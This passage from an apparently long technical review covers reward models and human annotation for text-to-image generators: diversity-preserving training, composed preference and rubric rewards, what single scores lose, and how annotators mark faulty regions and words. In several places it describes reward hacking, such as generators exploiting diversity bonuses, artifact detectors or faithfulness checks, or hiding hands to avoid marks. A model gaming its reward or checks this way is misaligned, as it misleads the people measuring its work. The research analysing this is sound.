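The untrained model had a diversity of 0.302. At 96%, DFR recovered between 15% and 40% of the diversity lost with the KL penalty alone. Strengthening the KL penalty was not a substitute, because at β = 4 the generator no longer reached 95%. DFR added only 3–9% to the time per training step. The experiments used rewards for correct objects and written text, so they don't show whether the same trade-off holds for a human-preference reward. DFR also preserves any biases in the original model's pictures.

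### Paying less for crowded pictures

Shekhawat and colleagues' November 2026 method, DARS, changes the reward instead of adding a penalty. It divides each picture's reward by the local density ρ, which measures how many similar pictures are in the same group:

ρ_i = Σ_j exp(−d_ij² / 2h²), scaled reward = R_i / ρ_i

Here d_ij is the distance between the features of pictures i and j, and h sets how close two pictures must be to count as similar. Suppose four pictures each have a reward of 0.9, and three are nearly identical. Each of those three has a density of about 3, so its reward falls to 0.3, while the fourth keeps its 0.9. In the navigation task, this adjustment spread the runs almost evenly over the four destinations.

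For images, Shekhawat and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite prompts for an unchanged generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different pictures in a group. With a reward that combined aesthetics and match to the prompt, DARS raised the Vendi score from 8.8 to 13.0 on ordinary captions, and the CLIP match stayed at 0.24. With a reward that only required the CLIP match to exceed 0.2, the Vendi score rose from 9.5 to 20.1, but the match fell from 0.26 to 0.22, so the pictures became more varied partly by drifting from the prompt.

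CADS, a simpler baseline, did about as well as DARS with the combined reward. It changes how the prompt steers the denoising steps and needs no reward training. CADS had a Vendi score of 12.9 and a CLIP match of 0.26. DARS adds little computation to GRPO, but these results don't establish that it would protect a generator whose own weights are changing.

A diversity bonus can also lead to reward hacking, because noisy, low-quality pictures can look very different from the rest of their group. DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, therefore caps its bonus for differences within a group. It also selects groups without extreme outliers and adds noise to the prompt's representation during training. DRIFT raised the diversity score after PickScore training to 0.469 and reached a higher PickScore than GRPO with a KL penalty.

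### Combining several rewards

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, studied a stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev. They trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare pictures without knowing which models made them. Training the generator on the preference model's score alone barely improved it. Its pictures did not get worse aesthetically, but they followed the prompt less faithfully than the original generator's, and the gap grew as training continued.

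Ban and colleagues therefore added a faithfulness reward. A language model breaks each prompt into yes/no questions, about 18 on average, and a VLM answers them for each picture. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. It encouraged the generator to add objects that made requested items easier to recognise. One prompt asked for toys formed only from the steam of a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Another reward penalises unrequested content, but only for prompts that call for strict adherence.

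| Training reward | Wins against the original FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% |
| Preference + faithfulness | 58.9% |
| Preference + faithfulness + penalty for additions, all prompts | 60.5% |
| Preference + faithfulness + penalty for additions, strict prompts only | 64.2% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash judged these comparisons, and each result comes from one training run. Human votes support the overall improvement. On Arena's leaderboard, the version in the last row scored 1,190, compared with 1,133 for the original. Averaging its weights with those of a second trained version raised the score to 1,202. By the usual Elo formula, that 69-point lead over the original means winning about 60% of comparisons against it.

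The second version also used detectors for two hacks that Ban and colleagues had found by inspecting failures, which were garbled text and photographic realism in place of a requested drawing style. If a detector found either fault, training cancelled any positive preference reward for the picture, but avoiding the fault earned no reward. The model trained with this veto won 63.5% of comparisons against the original model, while a model trained with the detectors' verdicts as an additional reward won only 52.6%. When a detector's approval earns a reward, the generator can learn to exploit the detector too.

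Using more rewards doesn't necessarily help. An existing recipe that combined PickScore, HPS and CLIP, with object and text checks in some stages, won only 29% of comparisons. Its preference scores may have failed to detect similar flaws.

### Which failures come from having one number

The best evidence against a single preference score is that generators trained on one sacrifice faithfulness to the prompt for beauty. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the score combining several qualities, so that an easy gain in aesthetics can make up for a missing object. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) makes the same argument, using a picture that scores well on HPSv3 but violates its prompt.

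However, Ban and colleagues also add their rewards together before training, so the generator still learns from one number per picture. The improvement came from measuring faithfulness separately, and ArtifactReward helped for a similar reason. Both results support measuring more specific qualities of a picture, but neither required locating its faults. Ban and colleagues also replaced the judge, a model of human votes, with a VLM that uses a checklist, so some of the gain may come from better judgement.

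*Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes reward hacking to using one final reward for every denoising step. This can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues gave each step its own reward in DenseGRPO and still saw slight hacking.

Other failures would also affect a region-level reward. The clearest is loss of variety, since a generator that made the same flawless portrait every time would have no faults to mark. Errors in the reward model are another. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack, in which training moves pictures towards inputs that the reward model scores wrongly. A network that predicts a heatmap of faults can also misjudge some inputs. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes evidence that reward models can mistake leftover sampling noise for fine texture, and a heatmap model could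 make that mistake in every part of the picture.

Generators might also learn to exploit region-level rewards in new ways, such as drawing hands in pockets so that the fingers can't be marked as flawed. None of these studies tests how easily a generator can exploit such a reward, but photographic realism fell in the BoxFlow-GRPO experiments, which used one.

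## What a single score leaves out

Researchers who collect more detailed feedback argue that a single score discards much of what a person noticed. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which two images get the same score, although one ignores part of the prompt and the other contains unrealistic artifacts. How much this matters depends on what information is lost, at which stage it is lost, and whether collecting many scores can make up for it.

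### Two pictures with the same score

Suppose the prompt is "Old fisherman in a red hat waving from a boat". In picture A, the fisherman wears the hat, but the waving hand has six fingers. In picture B, the hands are correct, but the hat is missing. Three people rate each picture from 1 to 5, and both pictures average 3. Four kinds of information are missing from that average:

| Missing information | Picture A | Picture B | Label that would record it |
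|---|---|---|---|
| Which aspect is at fault | Plausibility | Match to the prompt | A score for each aspect |
| Where the fault is | The waving hand | Nowhere in particular | Marks on the picture |
| Which prompt word is at fault | None | "hat" | Marks on the prompt |
| Whose opinion it is | Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 | Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 | Each person's own rating |

Marks on a picture can locate a visible flaw, but identifying a missing object requires marking the prompt. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) therefore told annotators to click the word for a missing object and not to mark the picture. Its dataset, RichHF-18K, has four scores, marked regions and marked words for about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic.

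### Three stages at which information can disappear

Some information is lost when people label the images. The label records whether someone chose A, B or a tie, but not the reason, such as a deformed finger or a missing hat. A model can still infer the reason from many other comparisons, but nobody can recover it from that label alone.

Developers lose other information when they fit the reward model, as they did with the ImageReward annotators' reports of malformed bodies. Those who average several people's ratings before training also lose the disagreement between raters at this stage.

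The last loss happens when the generator trains. Jin and colleagues, for example, combine Z-Reward's four aspects into one number at this stage. Suppose a GRPO group has four pictures, with A and B each getting a reward of 3 and the other two getting 4 and 2. The mean is 3, so A and B both get an advantage of zero, and the generator learns nothing from the extra finger or the missing hat. Even a nonzero advantage would not show that the hand was the problem.

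Better labels are useless if a later stage ignores them, but a later stage can sometimes supply information that the labels lack. For example, an object detector can detect that a hat is missing even if no annotator marked it.

### How much information a judgement can contain

We can put upper bounds on these losses in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A judgement with N possible answers contains at most log₂ N bits.

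| Judgement | Possible answers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two pictures, no ties | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice with a tie option | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One 5-point score | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Four 5-point scores | 625 | 9.3 bits |
| Right or wrong for each word of a ten-word prompt | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Faulty or fine for each cell of a 10-by-10 grid | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

The real difference in information between marks and choices is much smaller than the hundredfold difference between these bounds, because most cells in most pictures are fine and most of the answers are therefore predictable. If each cell independently has a 2% chance of being faulty, the grid contains about 14 bits. Faulty cells also tend to be next to each other, which makes the answers even more predictable. If a picture has exactly one faulty cell, its position contains at most 6.6 bits.

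The other detailed labels also overlap. Someone who marks "hat" as missing will probably mark "red" too, and an overall score largely follows from the aspect scores. The overlap is more extreme in *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a successor to ImageReward by some of the same researchers. *VisionReward* describes each image with 61 yes/no questions, 60 about the picture and one about its match to the prompt. The 60 questions come from 17 graded scales. Clarity, for example, has five levels and four questions, including "Is the image very clear?" and "Is the image clear?" A yes to the first implies a yes to the second, so only five patterns of answers make sense. Across all 17 scales, the 60 answers carry at most about 36 bits of information instead of 60.

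Noise reduces the figures further. If 22% of choices go against the majority, as estimated earlier for ImageReward, one choice supplies only about 0.24 bits about which picture most people prefer. Marks are noisy too. Information about a fault's location also helps only if the training method can use locations.

Detailed labels also take longer to produce. Liang and colleagues report about 3,000 hours of annotation with three people per image, or roughly 200 seconds per person per image. In the two HPD v3 examples with published times, people chose in under ten seconds on average. An annotator could therefore make 20 or more quick choices in the time one detailed form takes. A fair comparison would hold labelling time constant instead of the number of images.

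### The case for a single score

If the score really is what the developer wants to maximise, more detailed feedback wouldn't change the best possible generator. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, training multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded pictures by the same factor, whatever their faults. So if people truly like A and B equally, training should scale their probabilities equally, even if the developer knows about the finger and the hat.

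A reward model also contains far more information than any one of its scores. It can score every possible picture, and the differences between scores can reflect whether a hand is drawn correctly. If it gives a 3 to a picture of a hand with six fingers and a 4 to an otherwise identical picture with five, it has in effect learned to deduct one point for the sixth finger.

A reward model can learn from choices alone that people prefer well-formed hands, given enough comparisons. Suppose annotators compare pairs of pictures in which exactly one picture has a malformed hand and everything else varies at random. If they choose the picture with the good hand 60% of the time, about 100 comparisons are enough to separate this preference from chance by two standard errors. If they choose it only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000. Public datasets have hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so even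 the weaker preference could be detectable. In practice, this is harder because the model has to learn that hands matter, and hands vary along with many other features.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how many judgements a reward model needs before it learns that hands matter (sample efficiency) and how many pictures the generator has to produce before training can link a low reward to the hand (credit assignment). Detailed feedback could reduce both numbers without changing the goal. The argument also depends on the collected scores representing what people want, which the evidence on separate aspects makes doubtful.

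### Aspects that an overall preference barely reflects

Liang and colleagues compared PickScore with the four human scores in RichHF-18K. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| Model | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Match to the prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, as released | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on RichHF-18K | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
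| Liang and colleagues' model | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| ImageDoctor | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

PickScore barely correlated with plausibility, even though its training data came from the same source as these images. CLIP, the model PickScore is based on, reached a correlation of 0.39 after fine-tuning on the aspect scores, so this kind of network can detect at least some artifacts if its training labels cover them.

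The comparison is somewhat unfair to PickScore. Its training only compared images made from the same prompt, so the overall level of its scores for each prompt is arbitrary, which can lower a correlation computed across many prompts. Suppose PickScore's correlation with plausibility is 0.3 within each prompt, and the arbitrary differences between prompts vary twice as much as the scores within a prompt. The correlation across all the images would be about 0.13. This affects all four columns, so the gap between plausibility and match to the prompt is more informative than either figure alone.

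In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing images made from the same prompt. Their larger dataset contains judgements on 918,315 pairs of images. Three annotators rated the images in each pair on aesthetics, match to the prompt, detail and overall quality. "Detail" covers texture and sharpness as well as distorted faces, hands and limbs. The table shows how often each scorer picked the image that people preferred on each aspect.

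| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Match to the prompt | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| PickScore's design, retrained on this dataset | 70.7% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 57.5% |
| Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

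PickScore did little better than chance on detail, so comparing across prompts doesn't fully explain the RichHF-18K result. Ordinary CLIP was also 12 points better than PickScore at judging how well images matched their prompts. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that preference training can weaken a model's ability to check an image against its description.

MPS, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on these data in 2024, gives a different score for each aspect. Each aspect has a list of words, such as "face", "hands" and "limbs" for detail. MPS finds the words in the prompt related to the list and hides the others from the layer that combines text and image. Without this step, a similar network reached only 58.8% on detail. Part of the reason is that one score can put two pictures in only one order, so if A matches the prompt better and B has better detail, a single-score model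 must get one of the two aspects wrong.

These results could mean that PickScore is a poor model of what people want, or that it is a fair model of overall preferences that depend very little on detail. In the second case, even a perfect predictor of overall choices would do badly in the last column. The retrained version supports the second interpretation, since it improved on overall preference without learning much about detail. If people who choose in a few seconds overlook malformed hands, collecting more such choices won't solve the problem, and developers have to ask about hands separately.

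### Turning aspect scores back into one number

Most training methods need a single reward, so developers who measure several aspects have to combine them again. VisionReward uses a weighted sum. A VLM answers the questions about the picture, a separate model scores the match to the prompt, and the reward is:

R = Σ w_i · (1 if the answer to question i is yes, otherwise 0)

Xu and colleagues fitted the weights w_i to about 44,000 overall choices between images, using the Bradley–Terry formula with R as the score. Some weights came out negative, even though a yes always describes something good. The answers overlap so much that the fit can give one question too much weight and subtract the excess from another. Xu and colleagues repeatedly set negative weights to zero and refitted the rest. This left 27 of the questions with a weight of zero, including all four about whether details look realistic.

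The fitted weights favour the prompt heavily. Match to the prompt has a weight of 2.354, while the four questions about the quality of the hands have weights of 0.072, 0, 0 and 0, so the answers about the fisherman's hand barely affect the score. If two pictures differ only in whether the hands are perfect, VisionReward predicts that people will choose the better one 52% of the time, compared with 91% if they differ only in whether they match the prompt.

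The low weights on the hand questions are partly a measurement problem. The VLM answered two of these questions correctly only 26% and 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it made sense for their weights to be low. But the low weights also agree with Zhang and colleagues' results. Fitting the weights to overall choices gives little weight to whatever those choices neglected.

Fitting the weights took few comparisons. Accuracy on HPD v2 was 77.6% with 200 comparisons and 81.3% with 4,000, and it did not improve further with 8,000. This supports the argument that detailed feedback is sample-efficient, although the VLM first had to learn from 3 million answers about 48,000 images. The single-score model HPSv2 still predicted overall choices better on that test, with 83.3% accuracy.

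Other developers let the weights depend on the prompt. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to write a scoring guide for each prompt, with about four aspects and a weight for each. The VLM then scores two images from 0 to 4 on every aspect and adds up the weighted scores. It might give a large weight to the hat for the fisherman prompt, and more weight to anatomy for "a pianist's hands, close up". In the simpler *RubricRL* (2025), a language model writes yes/no criteria for the prompt and a VLM checks them one by one.

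RubricRM chose the same image as people on 72.0% of the text-to-image pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, compared with 60.2% for HPSv3 and 57.6% for PickScore. Qwen3.5-9B, the model RubricRM was trained from, scored 66.3% before that training, so about half of RubricRM's lead over HPSv3 comes from starting with a better vision-language model. On GenAI-Bench, RubricRM led HPSv3 by only three points.

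Gemini 3.1 Pro, not the annotators, wrote the reasons in the reward model's training data. The datasets contained only choices, so Kan and colleagues showed Gemini both images and the human choice, and had it write aspects, weights and scores that led to that choice. If an annotator rejected a picture because of its gloomy sky, Gemini could have attributed the rejection to a hand with six fingers in the same picture. This method makes a reward model easier to inspect, but it can't recover the annotators' own reasons, because nobody recorded them.

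The rule for combining the aspects also affects what the generator learns. *Unified Thinker* (2026) takes the plain average of three scores. *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to improve prompts, measures how far an image is from ideal scores on all aspects and adds a Chebyshev term, which depends on the largest single shortfall. To compare the rules, suppose A scores 2 for plausibility, 5 for match to the prompt and 2 for aesthetics, B scores 5, 2 and 2, and a mediocre picture C scores 3 on everything. Rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, they give these rewards:

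| Rule | A (six fingers) | B (no hat) | C (mediocre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distance from ideal, equal weights | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Largest shortfall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% weight on match to the prompt, 20% on each of the others | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The average gives all three the same score. C scores highest under the next two rules because they penalise serious faults more than mild ones. Only the last rule gives A and B different scores, because it assigns hats a higher preset weight than fingers.

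Training on a combined reward can also improve some aspects faster than others. When Jin and colleagues trained a generator on Z-Reward's four aspects, realism and aesthetics rose quickly at first, while match to the prompt and physical plausibility rose more slowly. A developer who stopped training early would mostly have improved realism and aesthetics.

Xu and colleagues avoid some of these trade-offs by using a pair for DPO only if the winner is at least as good as the loser on every main dimension. In their image experiment, this rule kept about 760,000 of roughly 1.76 million possible pairs. In a test on a video generator, ordinary DPO lowered the score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697, while DPO with the rule raised it to 1.766. VisionReward supplied both the training pairs and these scores, so the test is not independent. The rule would also discard the pair of A and B,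 since each is better on one dimension, and the generator would learn nothing from either fault.

### Averaging people who disagree

Even when each aspect gets its own score, averaging can hide disagreement between raters. Liang and colleagues average three annotators' ratings for each score. All three gave the same rating in about 25% of cases, but in around 15%, at least two of them differed by two or more points on a five-point scale. Disagreement can be much more common when artifacts are the main issue. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used prompts that often produce artifacts and had people rate realism from 1 to 5. The gap between the highest and lowest rating exceeded the study's threshold for extreme disagreement on 62.2% of the images.

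Some of this disagreement comes from how people use the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetics, one annotator's ratings averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65. The share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%, depending on the annotator. A picture's average can therefore depend on which annotators rated it. The annotators agreed more when they compared two pictures, since a strict annotator is strict with both. This is an advantage of preference pairs over scores, even though each choice contains less information.

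Other disagreement is genuine. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that it can reflect ambiguous requests or different values, and that the method of combining judgements determines which views a model can learn from. The fisherman with six fingers received an average score of 3, but one person gave it a 5. That person may have missed the extra finger or may not have minded it. A developer would want to correct the rating in the first case and keep it in the second, but can't tell from the score which case applies.

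When two users prefer opposite pictures, a single score must be wrong for one of them, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) tested a predictor that also takes a profile of the user as input. It was right on 61.4% of these pairs for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users. Individual taste is therefore partly predictable, but the improvement over a single score is modest so far.

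Marks on regions and words have the same problem, because developers usually combine them too. For RichHF-18K, Liang and colleagues average the three annotators' marked regions and take a majority vote on each word. If only one annotator marks the fisherman's hand, it stays in the heatmap at a third of full strength, but if only one marks the word "hat", the hat is labeled correct.

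## How people mark faulty regions and words

Annotators can show where an image goes wrong by clicking points, brushing over an area, or drawing an outline or a box. They can also click single words in the prompt or judge it phrase by phrase. The method affects what a label means, how long it takes to make, and how often a second annotator would give the same label.

### Points and clicked words in RichHF-18K

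Annotators for RichHF-18K, Liang and colleagues' dataset, work through one screen in a fixed order. They look at the image and its prompt, click on faulty places in the image, and then click on the prompt words that the image doesn't match. They give the four scores last, so that the scores reflect the faults they have just marked.

Each point stands for a disk with a radius of 1/20 of the image height. In a 512-by-512-pixel image, the disk is about 51 pixels across and covers 0.8% of the image, or roughly 32 of the 4,096 cells in a 64-by-64 latent grid. A malformed hand 64 pixels across takes one or two clicks. A bad fingernail also gets a full disk, so the marks exaggerate the size of very small faults. Liang and colleagues chose points over boxes because points are much faster to place and several can cover an irregular shape.

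Under the guidelines, artifacts include distorted, missing or extra body parts, warped objects, misspelled text, nonsensical content and excessive blur, unless the prompt asks for them. The 27 annotators saw between four and ten examples of each definition, but they still marked more faces and hands than necessary. Liang and colleagues think this is partly because people naturally look at faces and hands. The researchers kept giving the annotators feedback to make them less picky, and consider the remaining problem minor.

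Because the heatmaps average three annotators, a mark that only one of them made stays faint. Other datasets treat a lone mark differently:

- Sheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AGIDefect-4K*, have a three-person panel discard unreasonable marks and then combine all the others. A lone mark that survives the panel counts in full.
- *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) uses disks of the same size for 27,507 faults on 6,025 images, but settles disagreements by majority vote and an expert check. A lone mark would normally disappear.
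- Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, don't try to reach a consensus, because people perceive artifacts differently. Three annotators take turns outlining faults that the previous ones missed. Three people then rate marks as clear, ambiguous or not an artifact.

The same hand in the same picture could therefore be labeled faulty in one dataset and correct in another, even if the same people labeled it both times.

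### Labels for each element of the prompt

Many of the words annotators can click have no visible counterpart in the image, which makes them hard to judge. One RichHF-18K prompt asks for a fat orange cat with lasagna in its mouth, "shot on Leica M6". The final labels count "Leica" and "M6" as misaligned, although a viewer can hardly tell which camera a generated image imitates.

*EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses larger units. GPT-4 splits each prompt into elements and assigns each a type. For "A horse and several cows feed on hay", the elements are "horse", "cows", "hay", "feed on" and "several". Annotators rate the overall match between image and prompt from 1 to 5, then label whether each element matches the image. They can also flag a bad split or a prompt that makes no sense. Han and colleagues expected labels to be more consistent for elements than for single words.

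The dataset has 4,000 prompts and about 40,000 images from 20 generators. Annotators judged 64% of the colour elements to be correct but only 28% of the counts. They also recorded malformed people, animals and objects. For people, they specified the face, hands or limbs, but they did not mark the location in the image. If an image shows four hands, the label "bad hand" therefore doesn't identify which one is malformed.

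Three people annotate each image, and if their overall scores differ by two points or more, the image is annotated again. Han and colleagues report that the scores differ by less than one point on 75% of the images. With whole-number ratings, that would mean the scores on those images are identical. Since that is three times the rate of identical scores in RichHF-18K, Han and colleagues may have meant one point or less.

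### Boxes with reasons in SDG-30K

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, had 112 annotators draw boxes on 30,096 images. Four recent generators, including FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo, made the images from Pick-a-Pic prompts. The dataset is called SDG-30K, after "structured defect grounding".

An annotator draws a tight box around each fault, labels it an artifact or a misalignment, and writes a reason of up to about 30 Chinese characters. The annotator has to cite visible evidence, such as a left hand with six fingers, and can't just write "looks wrong". The annotator then rechecks the whole image for missed faults and adjusts the boxes, before two rounds of review.

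Boxes fit irregular shapes badly, but they keep faults separate. In a heatmap, two bad hands next to each other can merge into one blotch, so a written reason can't refer to just one of them. Annotators drawing boxes still have to decide what counts as one fault. Under the rules, they must split independent problems but may merge several small signs of the same failure, so five fused fingers could reasonably get one box or several.

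About 25% of the images have no marked fault. Roughly 59% have at least one artifact and 39% at least one misalignment.

Gemini 3 Pro, rather than the annotators, scored each fault's importance from 1 to 100 based on how visible and large it is, where it is, and whether it changes the picture's meaning. Zhang and colleagues checked 500 of these scores by having two people each sort 250 boxes into five levels of severity. The person and Gemini chose the same level for 64.8% of the boxes and were at most one level apart for 97.2%.

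The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most importance scores lie between 30 and 80, within the middle three levels. Someone who answered "moderate" for every box would also be within one level nearly every time. The rank correlation of 0.786 is better evidence that Gemini and people order faults similarly. But each box had only one human rating, so the check doesn't show whether two people would agree with each other more closely than Gemini agrees with people.

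### Marking something that is not there

A missing object is the hardest case for a method based on places. Liang and colleagues solve it by letting annotators mark the prompt and the picture separately. Applied to some invented errors, their rules give these marks:

| Prompt | Error in the picture | Word to click | Region to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman in a red hat | No hat | "hat" | None |
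| Fisherman in a red hat | The hat is blue | "red" | The hat |
| Fisherman waving | His arms are folded | "waving" | The arms |
| Two cats on a sofa | Only one cat | "two" | None |
| Cat to the left of a dog | The cat is on the right | "left" | None |

Only two of these five errors would appear in the misalignment heatmap, so a training method that used the heatmap without the marked words would miss the other three.

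SDG-30K does not mark words in the prompt. Every fault needs a box on the image, even a missing object, which counts as a misalignment. The box for a fisherman's missing hat can sensibly go on his bare head, but the box for a missing dog could go on almost any patch of grass. Wrong actions can also need very large boxes. For example, a model trained on these labels boxed an entire ballerina, about a third of the picture, because she was standing upright instead of upside down. The average misalignment box covers 9.9 times the area of the average artifact box.

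Missing edits are easier to mark in image editing because the original picture usually shows where the change should have been. In *EditRefiner* (2026), annotators mark missing, wrong and unintended edits as regions. They draw a box around the whole faulty object and place at least one small disk on the flawed part, so they don't have to choose between marking a whole hand and marking only its extra finger.

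Unrequested objects cause the opposite problem. If a dog appears in the fisherman's boat, an annotator can draw a box around it, but the prompt has no word to click.

### Brush marks and ratings compared

None of these datasets tests whether marks are more reliable than scores. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey and colleagues had the same people judge images in several ways. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

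α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same picture. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the set.

Suppose two people rate three pictures, giving 1 and 2 to the first, 3 and 3 to the second, and 5 and 4 to the third. The observed disagreement is 0.67, the chance value is 4, and α is 0.83. If the ratings are instead 3 and 4, 3 and 3, and 4 and 3, the two people differ by the same amount on each picture, but α falls to −0.25 because the ratings are now so similar across pictures that a one-point disagreement is as large as any difference between them. α therefore depends on how much the pictures vary as well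 as on how carefully people judge them.

For each skill, Eldesokey and colleagues chose 30 prompts and made images with FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo. The six annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. To assess artifacts, they brushed over every region that looked wrong to them and rated each image for realism. A separate set of prompts was for images containing text, such as a sign.

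| What people judged | Method | α | 95% interval | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Rating | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 | 62.2% |
| Artifacts | Brush | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 | 0% |
| Text in the image | Yes or no | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 | 28.75% |
| Text in the image | Rating | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 | 18.75% |
| Text in the image | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 | 3.9% |

Extreme disagreement means the highest and lowest ratings of an image differ by at least 40% of the scale, or two points on the 1-to-5 scale.

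The brush result supports region-level feedback less strongly than it appears to, because Eldesokey and colleagues calculated α from the fraction of the image each person marked, not from where the marks were. If two people each brush over 1% of one picture, 3% of a second and 10% of a third, their α is exactly 1 even if they never touch the same spot. The area fraction measures neither the overlap between masks nor the distance between their boundaries, which are the usual ways to compare masks according to *IMA++* (2025), a dataset of outlined skin lesions.

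The study's example heatmaps show how well annotators agree on the location of faults. They mark the same obvious defects but differ at the edges, where some people brush over a wider area than others. They also disagree about whether reflections and compression effects are faults. Eldesokey and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions short to imitate ordinary crowdsourced work, so stricter guidelines might improve agreement.

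The drop in extreme disagreement from 62.2% to zero means very little, because extreme disagreement was almost impossible with brush marks. The scale for brush marks runs from 0% to 100% of the image, so extreme disagreement would require one person to mark at least 40 percentage points more of the image than another. Sheng and colleagues found that more than 85% of faulty regions in their dataset cover less than 5% of the image. In Eldesokey and colleagues' own larger evaluation, four generators had artifact scores between 0.995 and 0.998, which implies that annotators marked well under 1% of the image on average.

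Small areas don't raise α in the same way, because the disagreement expected by chance shrinks too. But a few badly damaged pictures can largely determine its value, which may be why the interval for brush marks is so wide.

Area is also a doubtful measure of severity. Eldesokey and colleagues take the high artifact scores as a sign that recent generators have largely solved low-level artifacts. But on this scale, a portrait with a ruined hand covering 1.6% of the picture would still score 0.984, even though many viewers would reject it.

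### Words in the picture and words in the prompt

The word-by-word result in the table concerns text that the generator has drawn. Annotators mark each requested word as correct or not. Ordinary word labels can't record unrequested text, so annotators can also mark the gaps before, between and after the words where extra text appears. If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" but reads "OPEN OPEN 24 HOUS", two of the three requested words are correct and one gap contains an extra word, so the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

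This method clearly produced more agreement between annotators than yes/no answers did. Its advantage over a plain rating is less certain because the intervals for α (0.79–0.94 and 0.71–0.86) overlap. The better evidence is that α rose to 0.96 when Eldesokey and colleagues compared the labels for individual words and gaps, which means people agreed on which words were wrong and not only on how many. No comparable measure of agreement exists for the brush marks.

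However, checking the spelling of a sign is easier than deciding whether a picture shows "a futuristic sculpture". Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested labels on the words of the prompt in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, using the method from RichHF-18K. They used about 1,000 prompts from existing datasets and about 1,000 designed to test particular skills, with images from four generators. Three people judged each image. The first three rows of this table give the range of α across the generators, and the last row the average over pairs of generators.

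| Method | Existing prompts | Designed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Label for each prompt word | 0.66–0.82 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.36–0.78 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Yes/no questions about the prompt | 0.57–0.72 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Choice between two images | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Word labels were usually more reliable than ratings, though by less than the results for drawn text might suggest. The yes/no questions, like the elements in EvalMuse-40K, each check a single fact from the prompt. They were slightly more reliable than word labels on the designed prompts but less reliable on most of the existing ones. This only partly supports Han and colleagues' expectation that larger units are more consistent.

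People agreed least, on average, when they chose between two images, which is the usual RLHF label. They chose the image that matched the prompt better, not the one they liked more, and the two images may often have matched about equally well. Even so, the result weakens the idea that comparisons are always the most reliable way to collect judgements.

Annotators also answered "unsure" for 13% to 44% of word labels, depending on the generator and the prompts, compared with 2% to 20% of ratings. Some prompts require knowledge that an annotator may not have, such as what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like. The annotators of RichHF-18K and SDG-30K could search the web for unfamiliar terms. Eldesokey and colleagues instead showed three reference pictures next to images of landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products. This reduced "unsure" answers from 63% to 2.5% and raised α from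 0.47 to 0.57, or to 0.64 when people gave a rating instead of a yes or no.

### When a second person draws the boxes

Unlike the brush study, SDG-30K directly tests whether annotators agree on where the faults are. Sixteen people who had not worked on the dataset annotated its 1,151 test images from scratch, and Zhang and colleagues compared the new boxes with the original ones.

Two boxes match if they have the same type and overlap enough. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, often called intersection over union. Each box can match only one other. The F1 score is then twice the number of matches divided by the total number of boxes from both sides:

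| Agreement with the original annotators | Artifacts | Misalignments |
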